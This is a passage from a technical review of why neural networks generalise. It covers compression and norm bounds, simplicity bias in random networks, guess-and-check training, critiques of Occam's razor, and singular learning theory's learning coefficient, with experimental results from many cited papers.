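For a function with K of one million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights. With δ = 0.1, the sum of squares is about 500 and the norm about 22. However, the networks in the proof approach the formula slowly:

| K in bits | K/log₂K | Non-zero table entries in the proof's construction |
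|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50,000 | 375,000 |
| 1 billion | 33 million | 97 million |
| 1 trillion | 25 billion | 54 billion |

The recipe for choosing the table's size fails below about 65,000 bits, and a program for addition modulo 113 takes fewer than 100. Tighter packing might close part of the gap, but the theorem still cannot explain why small networks grok that task.

### What the penalty has to be

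Musat also considers training with a penalty, where the objective is the number of bits needed to encode the labels plus a coefficient λ times the norm term. If λ is close to log₂C/δ², where C is the length of the best two-part code, the best possible network compresses the data almost as well as that code. The logarithm in λ cancels the one in K/log₂K, so the penalty is roughly K bits. No program can compute C in general, but a rough guess may be enough, since guessing a billion bits when C is a million raises λ by only half.

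The fixed step δ matters more. In the toy model of circuit efficiency, four identical heuristics could split a logit between them, each with smaller weights, and cut the penalty to a quarter. With a fixed step, the penalty stops falling once the weights reach δ, and every further copy adds to it. Training normally stores weights in formats that can represent values far too small to matter to the output, so ordinary weight decay may behave more like the toy model than like the theorem.

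The network also differs from most in that it can loop without limit, though Musat expects the result to extend to other looped designs that can run any program. Transformers that write out intermediate steps and read them back also loop in this sense.

Even if training doesn't reach an exact optimum, a small norm might matter if random weights already favoured short programs. Ideally, they would follow the universal prior, which gives each function a probability proportional to 2^(−K). In a preliminary study, Musat found no such match for increasingly large looped transformers with weights drawn independently from one distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm approaches zero. If that number stays finite, almost none of the networks ever produce an output. The first case remains open because networks with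 large norms might still compute simple functions, and earlier work on networks without loops was more encouraging.

### Circuit size instead of program length

For networks that do not loop, the number of operations is a more natural measure of compactness than program length. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, relates this number to the weights of residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running signal. For a given function, Jacot counts the AND, OR and NOT gates in the smallest binary circuit that approximates it to within an error ε.

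For networks, Jacot uses a measure R instead of the ordinary norm. In its simplest form, R is the sum over all weights of the weight's absolute value times the effect on the output of a small change in that weight. If R is low, most of the network's connections can be removed with little change in its output. If one deletes weights at random, with a higher chance of keeping those that matter more, and scales up the remaining weights, about R²/ε² connections are enough for an error of ε. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 connections, whatever the size of the original network. This argument is approximate, and the rigorous proof uses a more complicated version of R.

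Jacot also proves a bound in the other direction, by building a residual network from a circuit. The two bounds do not match, so minimising R guarantees only a circuit whose size is at most the square of the smallest possible, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If 1,000 gates would do, the guarantee allows a million, enough for a long list of special cases. Jacot suggests the gap may be this wide only for functions whose best circuits have very irregular intermediate steps.

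Circuit size and program length also favour different solutions. A program that repeats one step a million times can be very short, but a circuit needs a separate copy of the step for each repetition. A network that minimises circuit size may therefore learn a moderate number of rules instead of a short procedure that takes a long time to run.

The most distinctive part of Jacot's argument is a bound on the circuit complexity of sums. For functions hard enough that the circuit must grow faster than 1/ε² as the permitted error ε shrinks, the complexity of a sum is at most a constant times the sum of the separate complexities. This makes the set of low-complexity functions nearly convex, since a mixture of two such functions also has fairly low complexity. Many proofs that gradient descent succeeds rely on convexity, so Jacot hopes to show that training finds a nearly minimal circuit, but has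 not yet done so. The same property also favours accumulated heuristics, because a sum of low-complexity rules still has fairly low complexity.

### A perfect network with large weights

Norm and description length can rank two small networks in opposite orders. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, studied strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They built a small LSTM, a network that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward, by hand. It adds 1 to a counter for each a and subtracts 1 for each b, which works for strings of any length. They then trained LSTMs of the same size under 3,360 combinations of settings and kept the one that did best on held-out strings. The training strings had up to 21 a's, and the trained network was correct on strings with up to 72 a's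 but failed at 73.

The hand-built network had a shorter total description than the trained network, about 3,920 bits against 5,880. But under a squared-weight penalty with a coefficient of 0.1, its loss was about 37,200, while the trained network's was 42. The hand-built network counts reliably only if certain internal switches are fully on or fully off, and Lan and colleagues achieved this with weights of 127 and 254. A weight of 127 takes few bits to write down, but it adds as much to the penalty as 16,129 weights of 1. A weaker penalty would not have put the hand-built network first, because another trained network had both a slightly lower cross-entropy on the training data and a far smaller norm.

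This shows that C2 can fail for an ordinary network on a simple task when the measure is the norm, even though a short general procedure exists and the network can carry it out. It does not contradict Musat's theorem, which fixes the range of the weights and concerns much longer programs.

### The best solution and the one training finds

Even where the solution with the smallest weights is compact, training still has to find it. The networks in Musat's proof look hard for gradient descent to find. Moving one non-zero weight to another cell of the table usually turns the stored program into one that does something unrelated, so a nearly correct table would rarely give a nearly correct answer. Other compact networks may be easier to find, but the theorem does not show that such networks exist.

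*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* treats the training objective separately from the search for its minimum. It proves that there are description-length objectives for transformers with a minimum within a constant of the length of the best two-part code for any dataset, as the limits on the network's size and running time increase. The constant depends on the code but not on the data. The proof compiles programs into transformer weights and gives short codes to weights that correspond to short programs. For training, the paper introduces a differentiable objective in which weights add less to the description length if they cluster around a few shared values or don't need to be precise.

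They tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. All the networks they compared fitted the training data perfectly:

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | Not measured | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 60.4% |
| Compiled from a program | Description length | 870 | 100% |

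The objective gave the compiled network a penalty more than 3,000 times smaller, yet training from random weights did not find it or anything close. C1 to C3 hold here almost by construction, since the short solution exists and the objective penalizes bits directly. The failure therefore lies in C4, the premise that small downhill steps can reach that solution. Training failed in a similar way when a two-layer network had only to copy its input. There the shared values had merged into a single broad cluster, so part of the problem may be specific to this objective.

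Abudy and colleagues started from perfect networks, so training did not have to find a good solution. On strings of correctly matched brackets, the initial network's test loss was 0.8% above the theoretical optimum. After 1,000 epochs of gradient descent, the excess was 1.0% without a penalty and 4.4% with a squared-weight penalty. The estimated description of the weights grew from 148 bits to about 4,900 in both cases, but this overstates the damage, because even a tiny change to a weight turns a simple fraction into a long one. The penalty also raised the training loss, so it was probably too strong. A genetic algorithm, which tries random changes and keeps the better networks, stayed within 0.1% of the optimum with a description-length objective. Gradient descent could not have minimised that objective, because it has no usable gradient.

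*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) explains why training can stop before it reaches the solution with the smallest norm. It analyses gradient descent with very small steps and very weak weight decay. Under its assumptions, the network first fits the data as if there were no decay. After a time of about 1 divided by the decay strength, it starts to move along the connected set of solutions that fit equally well, always towards a smaller norm. It stops where no small move along this set would reduce the norm at first order. A solution elsewhere with a smaller norm does not affect this path, so the analysis does not guarantee the smallest norm overall.

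In some problems the slide does reach the simple solution. Boursier and colleagues hid half the entries of a 20 × 20 table generated from three patterns, then trained a model that could use up to ten patterns on the rest. The model soon fitted the visible entries with a mixture of many patterns but got the hidden ones wrong. As the norm fell, all but three patterns faded and the model recovered the whole table. The theory covers smooth losses that reach their minimum at finite weights. This excludes classification with cross-entropy once the model classifies every training example correctly, because the weights then grow without limit unless weight decay is used.

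In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) asked whether, for classification without weight decay, the end point in Lyu and Li's theorem is a true optimum, meaning that it has the smallest norm that achieves a given margin. In fully connected linear networks, it always is. For two-layer ReLU networks, they constructed a dataset on which training from random weights has a positive probability of ending at a point that is not even a local optimum. Networks arbitrarily close to that point achieve the same margin with a smaller norm, but training does not move towards them. In their illustration, one neuron's weights grow without limit while another's never change, so the second neuron's share of the network shrinks towards zero.

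## The preference for simple functions built into network architecture

Weight decay and the tendency towards large margins act during training, but a network's architecture can favour some functions before training starts. Many weight settings compute the same function, and some functions have far more such settings than others. A training method that picked at random among the settings that fit the data would usually arrive at a function with many settings. If those functions are also the simple ones, the architecture itself supports C3, the premise that training favours simpler solutions.

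Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, study the preference for simple functions through the parameter-function map, which maps each setting of the weights to the function the network computes. Drawing the weights at random gives each function f a probability P(f), the share of random networks that compute it. P(f) acts as a prior, the probability of f before any training data.

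### Why common functions must be simple

Their main theoretical tool is an upper bound, P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b). K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the architecture but not on f. Dingle and colleagues had derived the bound for input-output maps in general and found that it predicted the behaviour of systems as different as RNA folding and a model of option pricing. It rests on a coding argument:

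1. A short program can list every function the network computes, together with its probability, because the architecture and the rule for drawing weights take few bits to describe.
2. Since the probabilities add up to 1, there is a code that gives each function a code word of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits.
3. The program and the code word together identify f, so K(f) is at most log₂(1/P(f)) plus a constant. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + constant).

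In practice, a compression measure replaces the uncomputable K, and a and b account for the difference. With a = 1 and b = 0, for example, a function of complexity 20 would occur in at most one in a million random networks.

The bound rules out complex functions being common, but it allows simple functions to be rare. Even an architecture that gave every function the same tiny probability would satisfy it. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks have a strong bias toward simple functions.

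### Random networks with seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network small enough to sample. It takes seven binary inputs and gives one binary output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 output bits, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, such functions. The network, with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons, can express almost all of them.

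The same functions came up again and again among the ten billion random networks, whereas if all functions were equally likely, almost certainly no two networks would have computed the same one. The probabilities closely followed Zipf's law, under which the function ranked r has a probability of 1/(88.7 × r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of possible functions. By this formula, the most common function accounts for about 1.1% of all random networks, and the thousandth for about one in 89,000. Over the whole ranking, the law implies that probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but the sample could confirm it only for roughly the top ten of those orders. Drawing the weights from different distributions hardly changed the curve of probability against rank.

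Valle Pérez and colleagues used a Lempel-Ziv measure of complexity, which counts the new patterns that appear as the 128 bits are read in order. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Probability also correlated with the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function and with how sensitive the output is to changes in the input, so the result did not depend on the Lempel-Ziv measure. When they trained the network on part of a function's table, it made more errors on the remaining rows for more complex functions.

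### Does training follow the prior?

The prior matters only if gradient descent roughly follows it, because networks are not trained by drawing random weights until one setting fits. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared two probabilities for the same function. The first is the probability that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small batch of examples, ends at that function. The second is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of getting the function by drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit the training set. The posterior multiplies the prior probability of every function that fits by the same factor and sets all others to zero, so it keeps any bias the prior has among the functions that fit.

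The researchers defined a function by the labels it gives to a fixed two-class test set. For each setting they trained between 10,000 and a million networks, stopped each one at the first epoch with perfect training accuracy, and counted how often each labelling appeared. They estimated the posterior using Gaussian processes, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. How often training found a labelling correlated closely with its posterior probability for fully connected networks, image networks and LSTMs, on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews, and with several variants of SGD. Posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training usually found the few labellings with the highest probabilities, which had low error and low complexity.

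This is good evidence that the architecture largely determines the outcome in such cases. But these cases are favourable, because the networks were wide enough for the approximation to work and most runs ended as soon as the network fitted its data. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) treats the agreement as a property of wide networks that breaks down when training reshapes a network's internal features.

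### Weakening the bias

A correlation between simplicity and good generalisation could have some other cause, and this is hard to test in ReLU networks because they keep their bias towards simple functions under almost any distribution of the weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, varied the bias by using ten-layer networks with tanh, an S-shaped function, in place of ReLU. When the random weights have a large spread, such networks enter a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and similar inputs can get unrelated outputs. The researchers compared a spread (standard deviation) of 1, which gives a bias much like that of ReLU networks, with a spread of 8.

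They trained both networks to fit 64 of the 128 rows and tested them on the other 64. The chaotic network generalised much worse on simple target functions. It tended to learn functions more complex than the target, while the ordinary network usually found a simpler one. Both did badly on very complex targets. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any given 64 rows, and a learner that picked among them with equal probability did no better than chance.

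The chaotic network was still strongly biased towards simple functions, producing the simplest ones about 10²⁵ times more often than an average function. But this bias did not outweigh the much larger number of complex functions. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so if the probability P(f) of each function falls as 2^(−αK), the total probability of all functions of complexity K is proportional to 2^((1 − α)K). Every level of complexity is equally likely when α = 1, but when α = 0.8, a random network is about 1,000 times as likely to compute a function of complexity 100 as one of complexity 50. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found that the distribution over complexity was nearly flat for the ordinary network and heavily weighted towards complex functions for the chaotic one.

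Starting from larger weights also changes how gradient descent proceeds, so the poor results might have come from training rather than the prior. The researchers addressed this by predicting the outcome without simulating any training. A function with an error rate of ε fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 random examples about once in 850 tries. For each level of complexity, the researchers calculated this probability for the most accurate functions and multiplied it by the prior for that level. The product matched the main trends for both kinds of trained network, which makes the prior the more likely cause.

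On handwritten digits and small colour photographs, a larger spread of initial weights and more layers again went with worse generalisation and a prior that favoured more complex functions. These networks were too large for the full calculation. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* claims only to explain why networks generalise at all, and suggests that much of the recent progress of large models such as GPT-4 comes from biases the training method adds.

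### Is gradient descent necessary?

If the architecture's preference for simple functions mostly explains why networks generalise, they should generalise even without gradient descent. The purest test is guess-and-check, which draws random weights repeatedly until a set fits the training data. The claim that networks found this way generalise is called the volume hypothesis, because it requires that, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise fill much more of the space of weights than those that don't.

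The hypothesis needs random weights to compute the true function with a high enough probability, p, and a rough calculation shows how p limits the error. Functions with an error rate of ε fit n examples with a probability of about e^(−εn), so among the weight settings that fit all the examples, they can outweigh the true function only while e^(−εn) is larger than p. The error of guess-and-check should therefore be at most about ln(1/p)/n. In the Boolean case, with 64 examples and probabilities from Zipf's law, this limit is 7% if the true function is the most common one and 43% if it is the ten-billionth most common, compared with 50% for guessing. If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, the limit would exceed 100% and guarantee nothing.

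Experiments on larger networks have produced conflicting results. As Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) recount in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Chiang and colleagues found that guess-and-check generalised about as well as gradient descent and improved as networks became wider. Peleg and Hein (2024) pointed to confounding factors in that experiment. In their own tests, guess-and-check did worse than gradient descent, and only gradient descent improved with width.

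Alexander and colleagues proved that both outcomes can occur in a simpler problem, where a model must reconstruct a large table, generated from a few patterns, from a limited number of measurements. The model multiplies several weight matrices, with or without a nonlinear function between them. They showed that as the matrices become wider, guess-and-check deteriorates until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. With two purely linear layers, this happens because each entry of the table is a sum of many independent random products. With enough width, the entries behave like independent random numbers, so fitting some of them doesn't help predict the rest. Gradient descent from small starting weights is known to generalise well on this problem, so it is provably better than guess-and-check here.

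Depth has the opposite effect. For linear layers with suitably scaled random weights, guess-and-check improves with depth until it generalises perfectly. Multiplying many random matrices tends to leave one dominant pattern, which makes simple tables much more common among the guesses. The theorem on width does not contradict the Boolean experiments, because it covers only activation functions that are symmetric about zero, such as tanh, and not ReLU.

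*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves an error bound for ReLU networks. The bound applies to a large network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly from all settings that fit n training examples. If a small network of width w and depth d can also explain the data, the large network's error is at most wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The proof extends a method that Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) developed for networks whose weights come from a fixed list of values.

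The method counts how many large networks contain a working copy of the small one. Placing the copy inside the large network restricts the weights that lead into the copied neurons. Some of these must match the small network, and those coming from surplus neurons must be close to zero to avoid interference. Any spare layers pass the signal on unchanged. The weights that lead into surplus neurons remain free. For a large network of width W = 1,000 and depth D = 10, and a small network of width w = 5, this restricts about 50,000 weights out of more than 9 million. Settings that contain a working copy therefore take up a far larger share of the space than the large network's size would suggest. If the weights are continuous, each restricted weight must also have some room to vary, and the resulting errors can build up from layer to layer, which is why the small network's depth d enters the bound.

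The result tolerates some noise. With m corrupted training labels, the bound becomes W(wD + m)d/n, even though the network has to fit the false labels exactly.

*Deep lifts* and the theorem on width are more compatible than they first appear. The bound grows in proportion to W, so for a fixed number of examples it guarantees nothing once the network is wide enough. Madhow and Wang show that a blind choice can generalise given enough data, but not that it generalises as well as gradient descent on the same data. In practice, networks often have far more weights than training examples, and whether they need gradient descent to generalise in that case is still an open question.

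### Does simplicity explain generalisation?

Two philosophical papers from 2026 question whether a preference for simple functions explains anything. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) starts from a theorem about simplicity in classical learning theory. The theorem concerns the capacity of a whole class of functions, which is how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary data. If the capacity is low, a function's training error is a reliable guide to its error on new data, wherever the data come from. The individual functions need not be simple, because a small class of very complicated functions has the same guarantee. The guarantee does not cover neural networks, because they can fit completely random labels.

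The newer accounts apply "simplicity" to single functions, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that links this property to generalisation. A single function's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the word makes an assumption about the data seem justified by Occam's razor. One could defend this assumption by arguing that the world is simple, that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them, or that particular fields such as image recognition have the right structure. They find the first defence unconvincing and think the last gives up on a general principle.

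Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, criticises the comparison with the universal prior. The universal prior is guaranteed to eventually predict any computable pattern correctly, but it is uncomputable, and every computable approximation loses that guarantee. Kolmogorov complexity also varies between programming languages, and the difference can be arbitrarily large for any particular string, which matters for strings of only 128 bits. Any computable learning method also counts as an approximation to the universal prior under some choice of language. Sterkenburg therefore accepts the resemblance between P(f) and a Lempel-Ziv compressor as an interesting finding about a particular bias, but not as evidence of a universal one.

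Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, defends the simplicity account with the idea of a soft inductive bias: allow a very flexible set of functions, but prefer the simpler ones among those that fit. Wilson argues that long-standing theorems already cover this. One of them says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model h chosen from a countable set has an error on new data of at most

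training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of examples and P is any prior that does not depend on them. If P(h) is 2^(−K(h)), then ln(1/P(h)) is K(h) × ln 2, and the size of a compressed file can stand in for K. A model that compresses to 10,000 bits and has 50,000 training examples is then at most about 26 percentage points worse on new data, with 95% confidence. At a million bits the bound is useless. Wilson cites a network with millions of weights for which a bound of this family guarantees an error below 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

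Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data compress well under the chosen prior, and whether they do depends on the data. The bound is still a guarantee for a single model once someone has trained and compressed it, so the claim that simplicity has no proven link to generalisation is too strong if it covers this case. But the bound cannot explain why training on real photographs leads to compressible models. Wilson also argues that the biases of stochastic training are unnecessary because good solutions take up far more volume than bad ones, and cites the experiments of Chiang and colleagues that Peleg and Hein dispute.

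### Simple functions without compact algorithms

The measure of simplicity matters even more when the choice is between a general algorithm and a collection of heuristics. Wilson's bound treats a 10,000-bit file the same whether it holds one long procedure or a few hundred short rules. The measures used for Boolean functions can favour the rules.

Parity, which asks whether an odd number of the seven inputs are 1, has a very short program. Its output string is also easy to compress, because the second half repeats two stretches of the first half. But parity is as complex as possible by a third measure, the length of the shortest disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF lists conditions, such as "inputs 1 and 4 are on and input 6 is off", and outputs 1 if any of them holds. Changing any one input changes the parity, so each of the 64 input combinations with odd parity needs its own condition.

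Mingard proves that a simplified network with discrete weights corresponds to such a list, and that random networks of this kind favour functions with short lists exponentially. Weight decay strengthens the preference. A short program is not enough, however, because parity has one and networks still generalise badly on it. By contrast, a function that outputs 1 on ten arbitrary rows and 0 elsewhere needs at most ten conditions, although it is just a stored list of exceptions. Specifying those rows takes about 48 bits, compared with 128 for a typical function, so it also counts as relatively simple. Nearly all its outputs are the same, which means it has low entropy, and earlier work by Mingard and others found that untrained networks favour low-entropy functions.

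Each condition in a DNF is a narrow rule that covers part of the inputs, so in this model a preference for simple functions is a preference for fewer heuristics, not for one algorithm that replaces them. Deeper networks can reuse intermediate results and may behave differently, but P(f) still includes every weight setting that computes f, whatever its mechanism. A random network that outputs 0 on all 128 rows usually does so because its final sum stays negative, which doesn't require any part of the network to carry out a recognisable procedure.

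In modular addition, the built-in preference was too weak to produce the correct function on its own. The transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained memorised the training pairs first, and without weight decay they never generalised. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* usually measured its networks at the first epoch of perfect training accuracy, when these transformers had only memorised. The correct function has such a short formula that it may well have been the most probable single function that fitted the training pairs, but the incorrect functions that fitted them were together more probable.

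## Singular learning theory: trading accuracy against complexity

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, studies the weight settings near one solution, rather than all the settings that compute the same function. It measures how far the weights can vary there before the loss rises, and predicts which of several solutions a Bayesian learner would favour as data accumulate. It supports a version of C3, the premise that training favours simpler solutions, without requiring weight decay.

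### Degeneracy and the learning coefficient

A solution is degenerate if some changes to its weights leave the loss the same. Suppose a network has two weights, which differ from their best values by u and v. If both weights matter separately, the loss might exceed its minimum by u² + v². The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a disc of area πε. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which only the sum matters and the excess loss is (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount changes nothing, so the low-loss settings form a long strip with a width proportional to √ε. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc's area 100-fold but the strip's only tenfold.

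As ε approaches zero, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor, where λ is the learning coefficient. The disc has λ = 1 and the strip has λ = ½. Each independent direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½, a direction in which it rises as the fourth power adds ¼, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. If the data determine all d weights, λ is d/2, so 2λ works as an effective number of weights.

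*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) works out λ for a larger case, a low-rank network equivalent to a 100 × 100 table built from r patterns. Its λ is about r(200 − r)/2, or roughly 100 for one pattern and 950 for ten.

The strip complicates the compactness argument because it means that duplicate heuristics add nothing to λ, even though they lengthen a description of the network. Two weights that do the same job and add their outputs have a λ of ½, the same as one weight doing the job alone. Heuristics that handle different inputs do raise λ, because each has weights that the data must determine separately.

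### The free energy

A Bayesian learner gives every weight setting a prior probability and multiplies it by the probability that this setting assigns to the data. Adding up the results over the neighbourhood of a solution gives that solution's share of the posterior, before normalisation. The free energy F is minus the natural logarithm of this sum, so the solution with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior probability. For n examples, Watanabe's formula is

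F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant.

- L is the average loss per example at the best setting in the neighbourhood, so nL is the total loss on the data.
- λ log n is the cost of precision. A setting whose average loss is 1/n above the best has had its probability cut by a factor of e, and worse settings lose far more. The settings that keep most of their probability fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of that volume is λ log n.
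- The multiplicity m comes from the logarithmic factor in the volume. When there is no such factor, m is 1 and the term vanishes.
- The constant includes the prior probability of the neighbourhood.

One more example raises F by about L + λ/n on average, so λ also governs how well the Bayesian learner predicts new data.

Suppose that solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A but a λ that is 50 higher. If the last two terms are ignored, B wins when 0.01n exceeds 50 log n:

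| Examples | B's saving in loss | B's extra complexity cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 691 |

If the two losses are equal, the posterior favours A at any sample size. Even a difference of 1 in λ gives odds of about 10,000 to 1 after 10,000 examples. *Patterning* (2026) treats λ as what determines which algorithm the posterior favours when several have the same loss.

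Complexity therefore decides between equally accurate solutions, while more data favours accuracy, however much complexity it requires. No solution can be more accurate than a short rule that is exactly right, so a low λ is enough for that rule to win. But if the best short rule leaves a few errors, a solution that adds a long list of exceptions will be favoured with enough data. Murfet and Troiani (2025) point out in *Programs as Singularities* that at small or moderate sample sizes, a wrong program with a low λ may dominate a correct one.

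### A crossover between polygons

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the formula on a network small enough to work out λ by hand. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers, then estimates the inputs from those numbers. Its weights represent inputs as arrows in the plane. In one solution, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the sixth input gets no arrow. In another, all six point to the corners of a hexagon.

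The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and a λ of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and a λ of 8.5. The hexagon's λ is 1.5 higher because representing the sixth input fixes three more numbers (the two coordinates of its arrow and a bias). The formula predicted that the posterior would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior for ten datasets at each size and saw the switch between 600 and 700 examples.

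They also trained the network by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the values of known polygon solutions, and the estimated λ rose at each drop. This matches the theory's general pattern, in which training moves from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones. However, they never saw training go from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though 1,000 examples is well past the switch. Such a step might be very unlikely in any one update if the two solutions are far apart or a region of high loss separates them.

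### A general solution that does not last

The same trade-off can explain why a network sometimes learns a general method and then loses it. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of 16 pairs (x, y). Each x is a list of eight numbers, and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The eight coefficients in that sum, called the task, stay the same throughout a sequence and come from a fixed set of M tasks. The network has to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs.

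Two methods work well. One is ridge regression, which estimates the coefficients from the pairs seen so far, shrinks them slightly towards zero, and works for any task. The other is a specialised method that stores the M training tasks and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the pairs better. The specialised method has the lowest possible expected loss on the training tasks, so ridge regression always does at least slightly worse on them.

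For M between 16 and 128, the networks' error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as they specialised. To explain this, Carroll and colleagues suppose that ridge regression has a higher loss but a lower λ, so training favours it early and the specialised method later. With more tasks, the gap in loss narrows and the specialised method has more to store, so the switch should come later. Their estimates partly support this. The λ of the specialised networks rose with M and overtook that of the ridge networks at around the values of M where the temporary phase appeared. Above 32 tasks, however, the specialised networks' λ levelled off. They had not expected this, and it may mean that the networks only approximated the specialised method.

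The formula also implies that networks should eventually stop using ridge regression for any finite M, but those trained on 362 or more tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest limited capacity or too little training as possible reasons, but could not settle the question.

Training found the general algorithm, but the algorithm later disappeared because the training data came from a finite list, and memorising that list is more accurate than using the algorithm. A preference for simplicity delayed the disappearance but did not prevent it.

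### When complexity falls

In these cases λ rises as the loss falls. In grokking, λ falls when a simpler solution replaces the earlier one, after the training loss is already near zero. This is consistent with the formula, because lowering λ at a constant loss also lowers the free energy. But the formula doesn't explain the delay, since a solution with equal loss and lower λ should have been favoured from the start.

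Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) therefore argue, in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, that λ determines which solution is preferable and the training dynamics determine when the network reaches it. They trained two-layer networks with squared activations on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds, and estimated λ from the training data alone. The estimate rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs increased. It kept falling after accuracy had levelled off, while a standard measure of the loss's curvature began to rise.

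Cullen and colleagues' formulas give weaker support than these curves. For a network with 1,024 hidden neurons, they put λ at no more than 27,136 for a memorising solution and at 80,896 for a typical general one, when the general solution should have the lower value. The two figures are not comparable, because the first was derived by varying only the output weights and the second by varying all the weights. They note that a general solution using fewer distinct neurons would have a proportionally lower λ, but it would have to use about 343 or fewer to fall below the memorising bound. In their experiments, the final λ grew in proportion to the network's width even though networks of every width generalised, so training evidently did not reduce the wider networks to one compact mechanism plus idle neurons.

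Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked λ while training two small transformers. They estimated it by taking noisy gradient steps around the current weights and measuring how much the loss rose on average. They used plateaus in the estimate to divide each run into five stages. One of the transformers, a language model with about 3 million weights, first learned which token (a word or part of a word) tends to follow the current one, and by step 6,500 it had learned common short phrases. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000 it formed an induction circuit, which applies a more general rule: find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that came after it. The estimated λ fell during the first part of the circuit's formation, for reasons Hoogland and colleagues could not identify.

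λ can fall without the solution becoming more general. The second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, learned in-context regression. Its λ fell sharply between steps 40,000 and 320,000, while the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs. Many weights in its final normalisation layer had gone to zero, which made the output insensitive to other weights and probably explains part of the fall in λ.

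### Measuring λ in larger models

By 2026 researchers had applied these estimates to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a 9-billion-weight reward model, but Ji and colleagues question what the estimates measure. They studied Pythia-1B at 154 points in training, on the task of closing nested brackets correctly. With standard settings, the sampler's noisy steps moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the sampler was no longer exploring near the trained solution. When the pull towards the trained weights was strong enough to keep the predictions intact, the estimate reflected little except that pull.

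They then restricted the samples to a region where predictions stayed nearly the same, and there the loss was almost exactly quadratic. Corrections beyond ordinary curvature made up about 0.03% of the estimate at a typical setting, so the subtler forms of degeneracy that the theory captures and older measures miss hardly contributed. The curvatures also showed no clear gap separating the directions that matter from the rest. The count of constrained directions kept growing as the measurement became more sensitive, and no single value stood out as the model's λ.

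The measurements were somewhat related to mechanism. Ji and colleagues removed each of 144 components in turn to measure its effect on the predictions. Over training, changes in a component's curvature tracked changes in this effect, with a median rank correlation of 0.51, though much of this came from a trend shared by the whole model. At the end of training, the rank correlation between a component's estimated λ and its effect was 0.64, but this fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text.

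### Does a low λ mean a short program?

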